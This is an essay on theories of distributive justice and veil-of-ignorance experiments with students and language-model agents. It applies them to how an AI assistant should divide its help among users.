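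Rawls thought utilitarianism goes wrong by applying to a whole society the reasoning one person uses to plan her own life. A person can reasonably put up with a dull afternoon for the sake of a good evening, because she will be there to enjoy it. But if an assistant gives Ana a hasty answer to free computing time for Ben, Ana doesn't benefit from his careful one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, quote Rawls's charge that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nagel similarly objected that utilitarians treat the competing claims of several people as if they all belonged to one.

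A utilitarian can reply that she claims only that Ben's gain is larger than Ana's loss, not that it makes up for the loss in Ana's eyes. Nearly all her rivals also accept trades of this kind. Parfit accepts that on the prioritarian view, too, a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh a benefit to someone worse off. So the separateness of persons can't rule out every trade between people. It does support the narrower demand that we justify a trade to the person who loses, and "Ben gained more" is a poor justification to offer someone who was already worse off than Ben.

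### Equality and levelling down

Nagel imagines a parent with one healthy child and one disabled child. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Otsuka and Voorhoeve put figures on a version of the case:

| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 99 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 100 |

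A utilitarian would move to the suburb because the total benefit is one unit greater there. Many people would choose the city. An egalitarian can explain that choice by saying that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for one child to be so much worse off than the other through no fault of his own.

Parfit distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. "Telic" egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, whatever its cause, even between peoples who have never heard of each other. "Deontic" egalitarians think it is unjust, so they are objecting to how somebody has acted. Parfit illustrates the difference with a case in which we are about to hand out goods in equal shares when the wind scatters them unevenly. A telic egalitarian has a reason to collect and redistribute them, but some deontic egalitarians do not, because nobody treated anyone unequally.

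The two beliefs lead to different policies for a company that offers an AI assistant. Ana was worse off than Ben before either of them used the assistant. If the company only has to be even-handed in what it provides, it owes them the same quality of service. If inequality is bad whatever its cause, the company also has a reason to give Ana more.

The best-known objection to the telic belief is that it seems to approve of levelling down. Suppose an assistant answers 90 percent of medical questions correctly for well-educated users and 70 percent for users with little schooling. The company can't find a way to raise the lower figure, so it removes the gap by reducing the higher one to 70 percent. Educated users now get worse answers and nobody gets better ones. Yet if inequality is bad in itself, the change must be good in one way.

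The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this. In a passage that Parfit quotes, he says that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is. He doesn't conclude that we should blind everybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." Most egalitarians are pluralists who also care about how well people's lives go, so they can condemn the company's decision as strongly as anyone. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with Temkin, because they think an unfairness clearly disappears when people become equally badly off.

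Parfit thinks the pluralist reply misses the point. His objection is that egalitarians find something good in levelling down, whether or not they would recommend it, and a theory can be wrong about which facts count in favour of an act even if its final verdicts are right. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, attacks what he takes to be the thought behind the objection, that an outcome can't be worse in any way unless it is worse for somebody. Most of us would regret a world in which the wicked prosper and the good suffer, even if nobody would gain from the reverse. Parfit says that his objection doesn't need such a general claim, because we can accept that deserved punishment or a kept promise is good without benefiting anyone and still see nothing good in shared misfortune. By 2012 he had concluded that the objection was forceful but not decisive, which seems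 right. Its force depends on whether one can see a loss of unfairness in the company's 70 and 70, and people who consider such cases carefully disagree.

The reply that equality is one value among several is enough to keep a company from acting badly if the company actually weighs the other values. A developer whose only test of fairness is the difference in accuracy between groups can pass it by making some answers worse, and the score doesn't distinguish this from making other answers better. Deontic egalitarians can avoid the problem altogether by holding that we have a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the worse off.

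The levelling-down objection applies only where making one person's help worse benefits nobody. If Ana and Ben are applying for the same job, a worse letter for Ben improves Ana's chances. Similarly, if a tenant and a landlord both use the assistant to prepare for a hearing, worse help for one benefits the other. Lowering the quality of one side's help may still be a bad idea in such cases, even though it isn't levelling down.

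### Priority, and choices that affect one person

Parfit's alternative is prioritarianism, which he calls the Priority View. He uses an analogy to explain why it doesn't depend on comparing people. People high up a mountain find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if no one were lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian helps the disabled child because of how badly his life is going, whether or not he has a sister. On this view, taking educated users from 90 to 70 is a loss that no good offsets.

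Parfit also compares two imaginary hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer agony for a hundred years. In the other, a billion people each suffer it for one minute, which adds up to slightly more time in agony. He thinks the first is clearly worse. A prioritarian can explain this by saying that the fifteen are far worse off than any of the billion, but an egalitarian can't appeal to inequality, because everyone within each hell suffers equally. A utilitarian might reply that a century of agony is much more than fifty million times as bad as a minute of it, so the first hell also contains more total suffering. The case still bears on how cautious an assistant should be, since a warning that mildly irritates a very large number of users may save a few of them from disaster.

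The most discussed objection to the Priority View comes from Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. Algander and Reisner (2016) describe Otsuka and Voorhoeve's example in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*. A healthy young adult will soon develop either a slight or a very severe impairment, with equal probability. The slight impairment would make it difficult to walk more than two kilometres. The very severe one would confine her to bed unless other people helped her to sit up and move about. She can have one of two treatments, but must take it before anyone knows which impairment she will develop. One treatment would improve the very severe impairment enough for her to sit up on her own all day. The other would cure the slight impairment completely.

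In surveys, people tend to be indifferent between the treatments, which suggests that the two offer the same expected gain. Otsuka and Voorhoeve infer that a doctor may give a single patient either one. But if half of a group will get each impairment and everyone must be given the same treatment, people prefer to help the severely impaired. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this preference is right. They think the two cases differ because a single person can weigh her own risk against her own chance of benefit, while in the group the people who lose are not the people who gain.

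This is a problem for prioritarians because of what they attach the extra weight to. If the family instead had only one daughter, with an even chance of turning out healthy or disabled, her expected wellbeing would be 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so a parent who thought only of her would choose the suburb.

Most prioritarians apply the weight to each possible final outcome and then take the average. With the square root as the weighting function, the city scores about 7.0 and the suburb about 6.9, so they choose the city, even though the suburb is better in expectation for the only person affected. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that these prioritarians treat one person as though she were many, which is the reverse of Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat many people as though they were one.

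Others calculate each person's expected wellbeing before applying the weight, so when a choice affects only one person, they always do what is best for her in expectation. This gets the daughter's case right, but it goes wrong when there are two children and the parent knows that exactly one will be disabled, but not which. Each child's expected wellbeing is again higher in the suburb, so these prioritarians move there, although they know that it will leave a disabled child at 30 and a healthy one at 70. Parfit combines the two approaches by giving some weight to both prospects and results. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this is the most plausible form of prioritarianism, but that it will still sometimes go against a person's interests when no one else is affected.

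Prioritarians have several replies. Algander and Reisner argue that the objection begs the question. It assumes that what is best for a person in expectation is always morally permissible when nobody else is affected, which someone who weights final outcomes denies. This is a fair logical point, but it won't persuade the many people who find the assumption obvious.

Parfit's own reply has more substance. He considers a case involving only Tom, who may be at 10 or at 80, though we don't know which. We can choose help that would raise him to 20 if he is at 10, or help that would raise him to 91 if he is at 80. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would let us choose the larger gain. In a second case there is also Ted, who will be at 80 if Tom is at 10 and at 10 if Tom is at 80. Here Otsuka and Voorhoeve want us to help whichever man is badly off. But nothing has changed from Tom's point of view, so Parfit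 asks why Tom would have a fair complaint if we neglected him in the second case but not in the first. Otsuka and Voorhoeve answer that somebody now has a competing claim. They also concede that in real life, where there are always other people to compare Tom with, one might rightly help him at 10 in both cases. They would explain this by the inequality, and Parfit by how badly off Tom is.

*In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that prioritarians can escape the objection with this reply, but that doing so weakens their case against equality. If they defend choices that are worse for everyone in expectation, it says, they cannot easily criticize egalitarians for seeing some good in what benefits nobody. Parfit answers that a choice can be worse for everyone in expectation without actually being worse for everyone, since the cautious choice benefits the person who turns out to be badly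 off. *Relative Priority* offers a middle position, on which the good of the relatively worse off counts for more, though inequality is not bad in itself.

How much this matters for an assistant depends on who is choosing. Suppose a man asks how to answer a letter from a debt collector. The assistant can't tell whether he has forgotten to pay a small bill or is about to lose his home, and the best answer for one situation would be little use in the other. He is like the daughter, one person with two possible futures. But a developer who trains the model to answer such letters is setting a policy for perhaps 100,000 people, some of whom are about to lose their homes. Some people gain from the policy and others lose, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve themselves would give extra weight to the worse off. Their objection therefore has little force against priority as a rule for training.

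In a conversation, the assistant can usually ask the user which risks he would accept. Parfit says that when a patient is unconscious and we don't know what he would want, we should avoid some risks that he could reasonably have taken for himself. If he is awake and prefers the gamble, we should respect that. An assistant that refuses or hedges on a user's behalf without asking him treats him like the unconscious patient.

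### Having enough

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, however well off everyone is. The philosopher Roger Crisp illustrates this with a bottle of fine wine that we can give to someone extremely well off or to someone even better off. A prioritarian must count the first person's pleasure for slightly more, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter. In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) appeals instead to compassion, which we feel for people in trouble and not for the less rich of two rich people. On his view, special concern for the worse off stops above some threshold.

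This belongs to a family of views called sufficiency, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made prominent in 1987. Frankfurt held that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more. One of his examples against equal shares has ten people who each need five units of something to survive, with only forty units available. If the units are divided equally, each person gets four and all ten die.

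Help from an assistant is often useful only above some threshold. Half an appeal against an eviction is worth nothing if the tribunal rejects incomplete forms. If a company has only enough capacity on its best model to complete eight appeals, dividing it evenly among ten tenants could leave all ten without a valid one. A utilitarian would also complete the eight, so the example is a stronger argument against strict equality than for sufficiency.

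As with any minimum, someone has to decide what counts as enough. Kuppler and colleagues report one proposal that puts physical health and autonomy (the ability to deliberate and make decisions) first. It would sensibly give a question about a drug overdose or an eviction priority over one about a holiday. But it includes no rule for choosing between a person far below the threshold whom we can help a little and a person just below it whom we can lift over it. It also gives no reason why a person's gains should lose their special importance as soon as she crosses the threshold. Frankfurt's followers can answer this last objection by reducing priority gradually as people approach the threshold, but the more gradual the reduction, the closer their view comes to Parfit's prioritarianism.

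### Help that talks down

All the views so far compare amounts of wellbeing, resources or needs met. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that egalitarians had forgotten what equality was for. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends money to disadvantaged people, with a letter accompanying each payment. In these letters, the board tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than other people's, and tells untalented people that others place little value on what they have to offer. Even if the payments were generous, the recipients would have good reason to send them back.

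Anderson wanted a society in which people stand as equals, without domination or contempt. As Kuppler and colleagues describe her view, everyone should have enough to take part in society as an equal, and inequalities beyond that are acceptable. Otsuka and Voorhoeve say that egalitarians of this kind object to stigma, the power of some people over others, servility among the worse off and arrogance among the better off.

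Help can be generous and still be wrong. A woman whose message is full of spelling mistakes asks how to challenge a decision to stop her disability benefit. The assistant puts more effort into her request than into most. It writes in very short sentences, praises her for reaching out, and drafts a decent letter, but it doesn't mention her right to a hearing because that might be a lot to take in. If we count effort, or even results, she may have done better than a fluent writer who got a brisk summary. A relational egalitarian objects that the assistant has treated her as someone who can't run her own affairs.

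Utilitarians and prioritarians can reply that humiliation hurts, so they already count it. Parfit similarly argues against Nagel that a loss of self-respect is a bad effect of inequality, and that we can object to it without valuing equality. This reply covers cases where the woman feels insulted. But she may never find out about the hearing, and she may like the friendly tone. A utilitarian then has to say either that it is bad for her to be misjudged in ways she never notices, or that nothing is wrong except her poorer chance of winning the appeal. The relational view gives a more natural explanation of what is wrong.

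Even a correct guess that she left school early wouldn't excuse how the assistant treated her. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* argues that even accurate portrayals of people can help keep a social hierarchy in place, so the right test is whether the treatment lets people take part as equals. By that test, plain language is fine, and plenty of lawyers would welcome it too. The assistant was wrong to withhold an option and not tell her there was more to know.

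When nobody is being demeaned or dominated, the relational view is much less useful for deciding who gets the last hour of computing time. Prioritarians and egalitarians can both accept the relational objections about stigma and power, so the view is easier to combine with their principles than to use as a replacement for them.

### Effort, caution and capability under each view

Utilitarians would put extra effort into the request where it does the most good, and prioritarians would do the same but give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Sufficientarians would have the assistant work hard until the tenant's eviction form is complete, and would then see no special reason to favour the tenant. Deontic egalitarians may want only the same standard of care for everybody. Only an egalitarian who cares about nothing but equality would shorten Ben's answer if the time saved went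 to no one.

The principles also disagree about how cautious an assistant should be. In the case of the thousand parents who ask about paracetamol, a utilitarian weighs the harm to the ten children who would get the wrong dose against the inconvenience and delay to the other 990 families. A prioritarian gives the harm to the ten more weight if a mistake would leave them very badly off. Relational egalitarians worry that either might be tempted to take a shortcut and give the dose only to parents who write well. A clear warning for everyone, or a question about the child's weight, protects most of the ten without judging any parent's competence.

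If a company withdraws its best model from paying customers and leaves the processors idle, it has levelled down. But if it uses those processors to let free users open scanned leases, it has redistributed, and all the principles give some support to that when the free users gain more than the paying customers lose. Relational egalitarians are most troubled by a gap in capability when it gives one person power over another, as when a landlord has a stronger model than his tenant.

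The principles agree more often than their defenders' examples suggest. If Ana is worse off than Ben and the next unit of effort would do her more good, utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians all want her to have it, at least until she overtakes him. They also agree that Ben has no claim to better help merely because he was born clever or into a rich family. Parfit points out that Rawls sides with the utilitarians Mill and Sidgwick on this question, against people who think we are entitled to whatever our talents bring us. A company may have good reasons to charge for its best model, such as needing the revenue to run the free one, but ability to pay is not in itself a reason to give someone better help under any of these principles.

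The remaining cases are those in which the better-off user would gain more from the same help, as Ben did in the table. If these cases are rare, which is an empirical question, a company can make most of its decisions without choosing between the principles.

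## Choosing a principle without knowing one's own position

Ben has an obvious reason to recommend the utilitarian division, which gives him all four units of effort, and Ana has an equally obvious reason to recommend maximin. We could remove both reasons by making them choose a rule before they learn which of the two they will be. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance.

John Harsanyi and John Rawls used this idea to argue for different principles of distribution. Experimenters have since put students, online volunteers and language models in roughly the situation the two men described.

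### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, begins with the difference between preferring an arrangement and judging it. A man might prefer capitalism because he is rich under it and would be a minor official under socialism. That is a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he compared the two systems without knowing his place in either. Harsanyi describes that judgement as a calculation:

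1. The chooser assumes that he has the same chance, 1/n, of turning out to be each of the n people in the society.
2. He imagines having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. To judge a dormitory menu full of fish, for example, he considers how much the students there like fish.
3. He picks the option with the highest expected utility.

If people's utilities are u₁, u₂, … , uₙ, his expected utility is u₁/n + u₂/n + … + uₙ/n, which is the average. He therefore picks whichever option has the highest average utility. As long as the number of people stays the same, that option also has the highest total, so the calculation leads to utilitarianism. (This is a separate argument from the aggregation theorem, which involves no veil.)

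Suppose the chooser has an even chance of being Ana or Ben. If all the effort goes to Ben, the chooser can expect ½ × 4 + ½ × 28 = 16. Each unit that goes to Ana instead lowers this by ½, down to 14 when she gets all four. The chooser therefore gives everything to Ben.

That calculation treats the wellbeing figures as utilities. A chooser who dislikes taking risks with his wellbeing would calculate differently. If his utility is the square root of wellbeing, he gives Ana about 2.53 units, just as the square-root prioritarian did. If his utility follows the Atkinson form with a γ above about 1.41, he gives her everything, as maximin would, even though he still assumes equal chances and maximises expected utility. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, accepts that strong enough aversion to risk could bring average utility very close to his own principle in practice. We therefore can't tell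 which theory someone holds just because they favour the worst off behind a veil.

### A choice without probabilities

Rawls calls his imagined situation the original position. The people in it know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, aims in life or attitude to risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they choose from a list of the major conceptions of justice. Their choice will govern society's basic structure, meaning the main institutions that shape people's prospects.

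Rawls reasons that nobody in this situation can expect more than an equal share, and nobody has a reason to accept less, so they start from equal liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. But some inequalities would make everyone better off, such as higher pay that covers the cost of training for skilled work. People who don't envy each other have no reason to refuse these. Because everyone started out equal, those who would gain least can veto any inequality that doesn't benefit them. This leads to the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income and authority only if they benefit the worst off. Equal basic liberties and fair opportunity come first, and nobody may trade them away for more income.

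He then supports the conclusion with the maximin rule for uncertain choices, which is to take the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls says that this is usually a poor rule, but that it makes sense when three conditions hold:

- The chooser has no sound basis for estimating how likely the outcomes are.
- He cares little about gains above the minimum he can be sure of.
- The other options could turn out in ways he could hardly accept.

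Rawls thinks the original position meets all three conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The principle of average utility might permit a society to restrict some people's liberty for the greater benefit of others. He thinks it would be unwise to risk being one of those people when his own principles already guarantee a decent life.

The second and third conditions depend on what is at stake. Behind a veil, Ana and Ben can guarantee 12 by choosing maximin, or accept an even chance of 4 or 28. If 4 means a few more weeks of looking for work, many sensible people would take the gamble. If 4 means losing one's home, and 12 is enough to live on securely, Rawls's caution is much easier to share.

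### The dispute about equal chances

Harsanyi's first step is the premise that most clearly divides him from Rawls. Rawls objects that nothing the parties know about their society supports a chance of 1/n. The figure comes only from the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence favouring any of them. Rawls argues that someone who has to justify a momentous decision to their descendants should give little weight to such a number. He concludes that relying on it is an indirect way of stipulating the utilitarian principle.

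Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can have either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if she loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if the outcome you bet on is at least as likely as the other. Someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain. Harsanyi sees no reason for people to think they are almost certain to be the worst-off person in society.

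He adds in a footnote that we can also read equal chances as a moral principle that gives everybody's interests the same weight. This reading is easier to defend because it doesn't require evidence about anyone's chances. But it supports Rawls's complaint, since equal weights become an assumption of the argument rather than its conclusion. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, similarly traces the disagreement to different moral ideals. On Moehler's account, Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity, Harsanyi's represents impersonality, and neither man made a mistake in decision theory.

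Rawls also rejects the second step. He objects that Harsanyi's chooser values each possible life by the standards of the person living it, and so has no aims of his own by which to compare them. Harsanyi answers that the same psychological laws govern everybody. If I had your biology and history, I would have your tastes, so comparing your utility with mine means comparing two states that I could be in. This explains how we might compare two lives, but Rawls's objection is also about commitment. A devout person may refuse to treat her faith as something she could swap for an equally satisfying life without it. This is a serious problem for a theory of religious liberty, but a much smaller one for deciding who gets help with a tax letter.

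A company is rarely as ignorant as the people in Rawls's original position. In the paracetamol example, ten parents in a thousand would misread the answer. A parent behind a veil of ignorance could therefore put her own chance of misreading it at 1 percent, based on evidence rather than on the principle of insufficient reason. To apply Rawls's argument here, we would need a reason to withhold that figure from her.

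### Counterexamples to maximin

Harsanyi argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. You would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires you to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however much you want the job. You could never cross a street under the same rule. This is a good objection to maximin as a general rule for uncertain choices, but Rawls never recommended it as one.

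Harsanyi's other examples concern the difference principle itself. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says the principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. This is less clear than it seems, because whoever goes without the drug will die. If the two have had equally good lives so far, the worst result is the same either way. Under leximin, the lexical version of Rawls's principle, the doctor then compares the survivors and gives the drug to the patient who would live for decades. According to *Original position arguments*, both Parfit and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs think Rawls's reasoning supports leximin.

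Another example is harder to answer. A society can spend its spare resources on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. Both maximin and leximin choose the training, even if its cost would deprive many gifted people of a university education.

Rawls considers a similar numerical problem. One option gives either 0 or n, and the other either 1/n or 1. Maximin always requires choosing the second, so when n is 1,000 it means giving up a chance at 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001. Rawls replies that such choices don't arise in designing the institutions of a whole society, where open competition and wide opportunity tend to limit large inequalities. He says social justice isn't a matter of allocating amounts of something among given individuals.

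Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also says that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and gives reasons for the standard that don't rely on the rule. He responds to the medical and educational examples by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which isn't meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi calls this "a singularly inept defense". He says we can easily enlarge the examples by asking whether a country should give priority to the hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asks at what number of people one morality could replace another.

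Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't make the difference. Rawls has a better reply if he distinguishes the cases by subject. His principle covers the institutions that shape people's whole lives, and hospitals ration drugs within those institutions. But this reply means his theory gives little direct support to maximin as a rule for an AI assistant. When we split four units of effort between two job applicants, we are dividing a resource between particular people, one of whom may well gain far more than the other. The support would be stronger if access to an assistant came to determine who could find work or claim benefits, as access to schooling does now.

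Rawls describes conditions under which people might reasonably accept utilitarianism. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued that self-interested people who face a long series of decisions would agree to maximise utility each time, because each of them could expect to gain overall. Rawls thinks this argument fails for the main questions of justice, whose effects are large and lasting, but might hold for lesser questions of policy. It seems to fit much of an assistant's work. Someone who gets a short answer about a recipe today may get a long one about her lease tomorrow, and be better off over the year than if the assistant had divided its effort evenly. The argument doesn't work for a user who struggles with the language, because she would probably lose out nearly every time.

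### What groups of students chose

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested these predictions in experiments with students, which they published as a book in 1992. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, describe a baseline of 34 groups, each with five students. The students considered four principles for distributing income:

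- maximise the lowest income, which is maximin applied to income
- maximise the average income
- maximise the average once everyone has a guaranteed minimum, which is the floor principle
- maximise the average while limiting the range between the highest and lowest incomes

Each student first ranked the principles alone, studied examples of the income distributions each principle would produce, took a comprehension test and ranked the principles again. In four practice rounds, the students picked a principle, and a random draw placed them in one of five income classes. They received a dollar for every $10,000 of income and saw what they would have earned under the other principles.

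The five students then had to agree on one principle. They knew the stakes would be higher than during practice, but they didn't know which distributions the experimenters would use. They talked for at least five minutes and confirmed their choice by secret ballot. If they didn't agree unanimously, a random draw determined their pay.

Of the 34 groups, 23 chose the floor principle. One chose maximin, one chose the plain average, two chose the limited range and seven didn't reach agreement. The students were free to propose other principles, but no new ones emerged.

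This is awkward for Rawls, because the floor principle weakens the third condition for using maximin. If the floor is high enough, nobody ends up in an intolerable position, so there is less reason to give up a higher average. Rawls later treated average utility with a guaranteed minimum as the strongest rival to the difference principle, and admitted that his argument against it was less conclusive than his argument against average utility alone.

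Only one group wanted the highest average income. This counts against maximising average income, but much less against Harsanyi's utilitarianism, because the students were choosing how to distribute income and his principle concerns utility. If an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, the distribution with the highest average utility may well include an income floor.

Two groups could also both vote for a floor and want quite different societies, because the principle can match utilitarianism, maximin or something in between, depending on the level of the floor.

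Some features of the experiment may have encouraged compromise. A group split between maximin and the average could settle on the floor principle, which offers something to both sides, and students had a reason to settle because their pay was left to chance if they failed to agree. The worst outcome for a student was a small payment, which is far less serious than the loss of liberty that worried Rawls. The participants came from universities in the United States, Canada and Poland, so they can't represent the world's population.

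### Caution, concern for others and the greater good

A student who chooses a floor may be insuring himself, or he may care about whoever ends up at the bottom. The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separated these motives in a 2010 study by comparing choices behind a veil that affected other people with risky choices that affected only the chooser. If the veil only measured risk aversion, people should choose alike in both. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports that her participants gave the worst-off position more priority when other people were affected. When Weidinger and colleagues asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant, appeals to fairness likewise predicted the choices far better than attitudes to risk did.

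Harsanyi and Rawls both describe choosers who pursue their own interests, and rely on the veil of ignorance to make those choices impartial. Real participants seem to bring a sense of fairness with them. That is encouraging for anyone who wants people to take the worst off seriously, but it means the participants' choices partly reflect moral opinions they already held, so we can't treat the result as independent support for those opinions.

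Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) found what looks like the opposite. In seven experiments with 6,261 people, they asked some participants to think about what they would want if they could turn out to be anyone affected by a dilemma. These participants then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma. They made more utilitarian choices than other participants about a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one and a policy for self-driving cars. They were also more willing to give real money to a more effective charity instead of a less effective one.

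The difference in task explains much of this. Suppose we can save five people only by sacrificing one. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if we make the sacrifice, and a one-in-six chance if we don't. Maximin ranks the two options equally, since somebody dies either way. Leximin ranks saving the five higher, because then only one person ends up in the worst position. Someone who cares above all about the worst off can therefore make the same choice as a utilitarian. The two conflict only when the option with the greater total leaves the worst-off person in a worse position, as in the example of Ana and Ben.

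The options people are offered also affect which principle they seem to support. If someone behind the veil wants the largest total that gives both people at least 8, she will choose (8, 22) from (4, 28), (8, 22) and (12, 16). Without that option, she will choose (12, 16), and we may mistake her for a supporter of maximin. Participants in the studies by Weidinger and colleagues could choose only between a principle that helped the most disadvantaged and one that maximised the total, so anyone who preferred a floor had to pick one of those. Similarly, a survey about paracetamol that offered only "answer" and "refuse" would not identify parents who would like an answer with a clear warning.

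### Groups of AI agents

Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents, language models that act on instructions and talk to one another. They told the agents to behave like college students, gave them a limited memory and had them speak in turn, by default for up to ten rounds. The agents received imaginary money and couldn't propose new principles. The main runs used three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Other runs used three Chinese models or three American ones from OpenAI and xAI. The researchers also varied the language of the instructions in runs with the Gemini models.

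| Who took part | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited range | No agreement | Total groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini, main runs | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| OpenAI and xAI models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| Gemini, English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Gemini, Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
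| Gemini, Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

In the main runs, 29 of 33 groups chose the floor principle, a larger share than among the students. With samples this small, chance could explain some of that gap. Chance is much less likely to explain why 14 groups of Chinese models chose maximin, when no group did so in the main runs. Language also had a large effect. In Spanish, 15 of the 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four in English.

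The agreement in the main runs is weaker evidence than 29 independent votes would be. All the groups used a few closely related models, which presumably learned from much the same text, and that text may well include discussions of Rawls and the original experiment. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, lists several ways a model could arrive at answers that sound impartial. The model might reason about the structure of the choice, average the opinions in its training text, repeat the views of the institutions that write most of that text, or follow habits that developers rewarded later in training. The answers may read the same in each case.

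Neuman suggests ways to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could compare models before and after the later stages of training. They could also give a model the incomes and health of imaginary peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, and check whether its judgement changes when the same facts are attached to familiar groups. If it does, the model is responding to associations with the names and not only to who is worse off.

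Even a model that passed these tests would have nothing at stake in its choice. It can't turn out to be Ana, and it won't go hungry if its imaginary income is low. The veil is meant to stop people from favouring themselves, but a model has no income or social class of its own to favour.

The experiment suggests that if a company relied on an assistant's default way of dividing help, the principle might change when the company switched models or when users wrote in Spanish. That would be hard to justify to a Spanish speaker. Deck and colleagues caution that we don't yet know how well behaviour in such experiments predicts behaviour in real use, so the company would have to test its own system.

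### From what people choose to what is just

Even if everybody behind a veil chose the same principle, we would still need to explain why that makes it just. Rawls considers a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle in the original position even at the risk of becoming a slave himself. Rawls says he can't reply that nobody ever made such an agreement, because his own agreement is imaginary too. He has to show that people in the original position would reject the slaveholder's principle.

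On this view, an imaginary agreement matters because it is a reasonable choice made under fair conditions, not because it binds anyone as a signed contract would. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about which conditions are fair and which choice is reasonable under them, so the agreement can't settle their dispute. Each can also imagine a descendant who would object to the other's principle. Rawls thinks of someone at the bottom of society whose ancestor gambled on the principle of average utility, and Harsanyi thinks of someone who can't get a life-saving drug because an ancestor voted for maximin.

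Experiments are even further from Rawls's thought experiment, because students in a laboratory know their own talents, politics and taste for risk. Rawls deliberately excludes knowledge of one's taste for risk, because he thinks principles of justice shouldn't depend on how much people enjoy gambling. So the 23 groups that chose a floor don't refute him, and they wouldn't have proved him right by choosing maximin. Majority support doesn't make a principle just either, since a majority can be selfish or mistaken. Similarly, Neuman writes that language models can't make a distribution legitimate just by recommending it.

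Experiments can still provide limited evidence for or against a principle. Rawls holds that an agreement is valid only if people could keep to it however things turned out, and whether they could depends partly on human psychology. If nearly everyone who ended up at the bottom found a rule unbearable, that would be a reason to doubt that they could have agreed to it in good faith. The reasons people give behind a veil may also alert a developer to a harm it had not considered.

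The veil is most convincing as a way to rule out bad principles. Rawls says that nobody in the original position would propose special privileges for people exactly six feet tall, since they couldn't know whether they would benefit. A rule that gave better medical answers to users with English surnames would fail for the same reason. Utilitarianism, prioritarianism and the floor principle all pass this test, because none of them refers to particular people or favours a group for its own sake.

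Anyone who runs such an exercise must also decide whom the chooser might turn out to be. If a company asks its users to imagine being any other user, they may agree to use all its spare computing time to improve answers. If they must also imagine being someone who has no internet connection, or whose language the assistant handles badly, they have a reason to use some of that time to reach more people.

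## Experiments on principles for an AI assistant

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students preferred a guaranteed minimum when dividing income, but people might want something else from an AI system that divides its help. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and the University of Oxford tested this in five online studies with 2,508 people. They wanted a way to choose principles without relying on people's reactions to particular dilemmas or on a moral theory favoured by an expert. They asked about general principles because the public can read and debate these much more easily than a large dataset of individual decisions.

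### The harvesting game

Each participant joined a group of four players, each with a field of trees to harvest. A random draw assigned the fields, which ranged from very few trees to a great many, and each tree harvested raised that player's bonus. An AI assistant could harvest extra trees for some of the players. The other three players in each group were computer programs, but the researchers told participants this beforehand only in study 4.

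The researchers told each participant that she would choose one of two principles for the assistant to follow for the whole group, and that nobody else would find out who had chosen. Under the maximising principle, the assistant would "Collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the richer fields, where its help produced more. Under the worst-off principle, it would harvest for the players who had the poorest fields when the round began, described in the instructions as the "most disadvantaged". Some participants learned which field they had before they chose. The others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned it afterwards.

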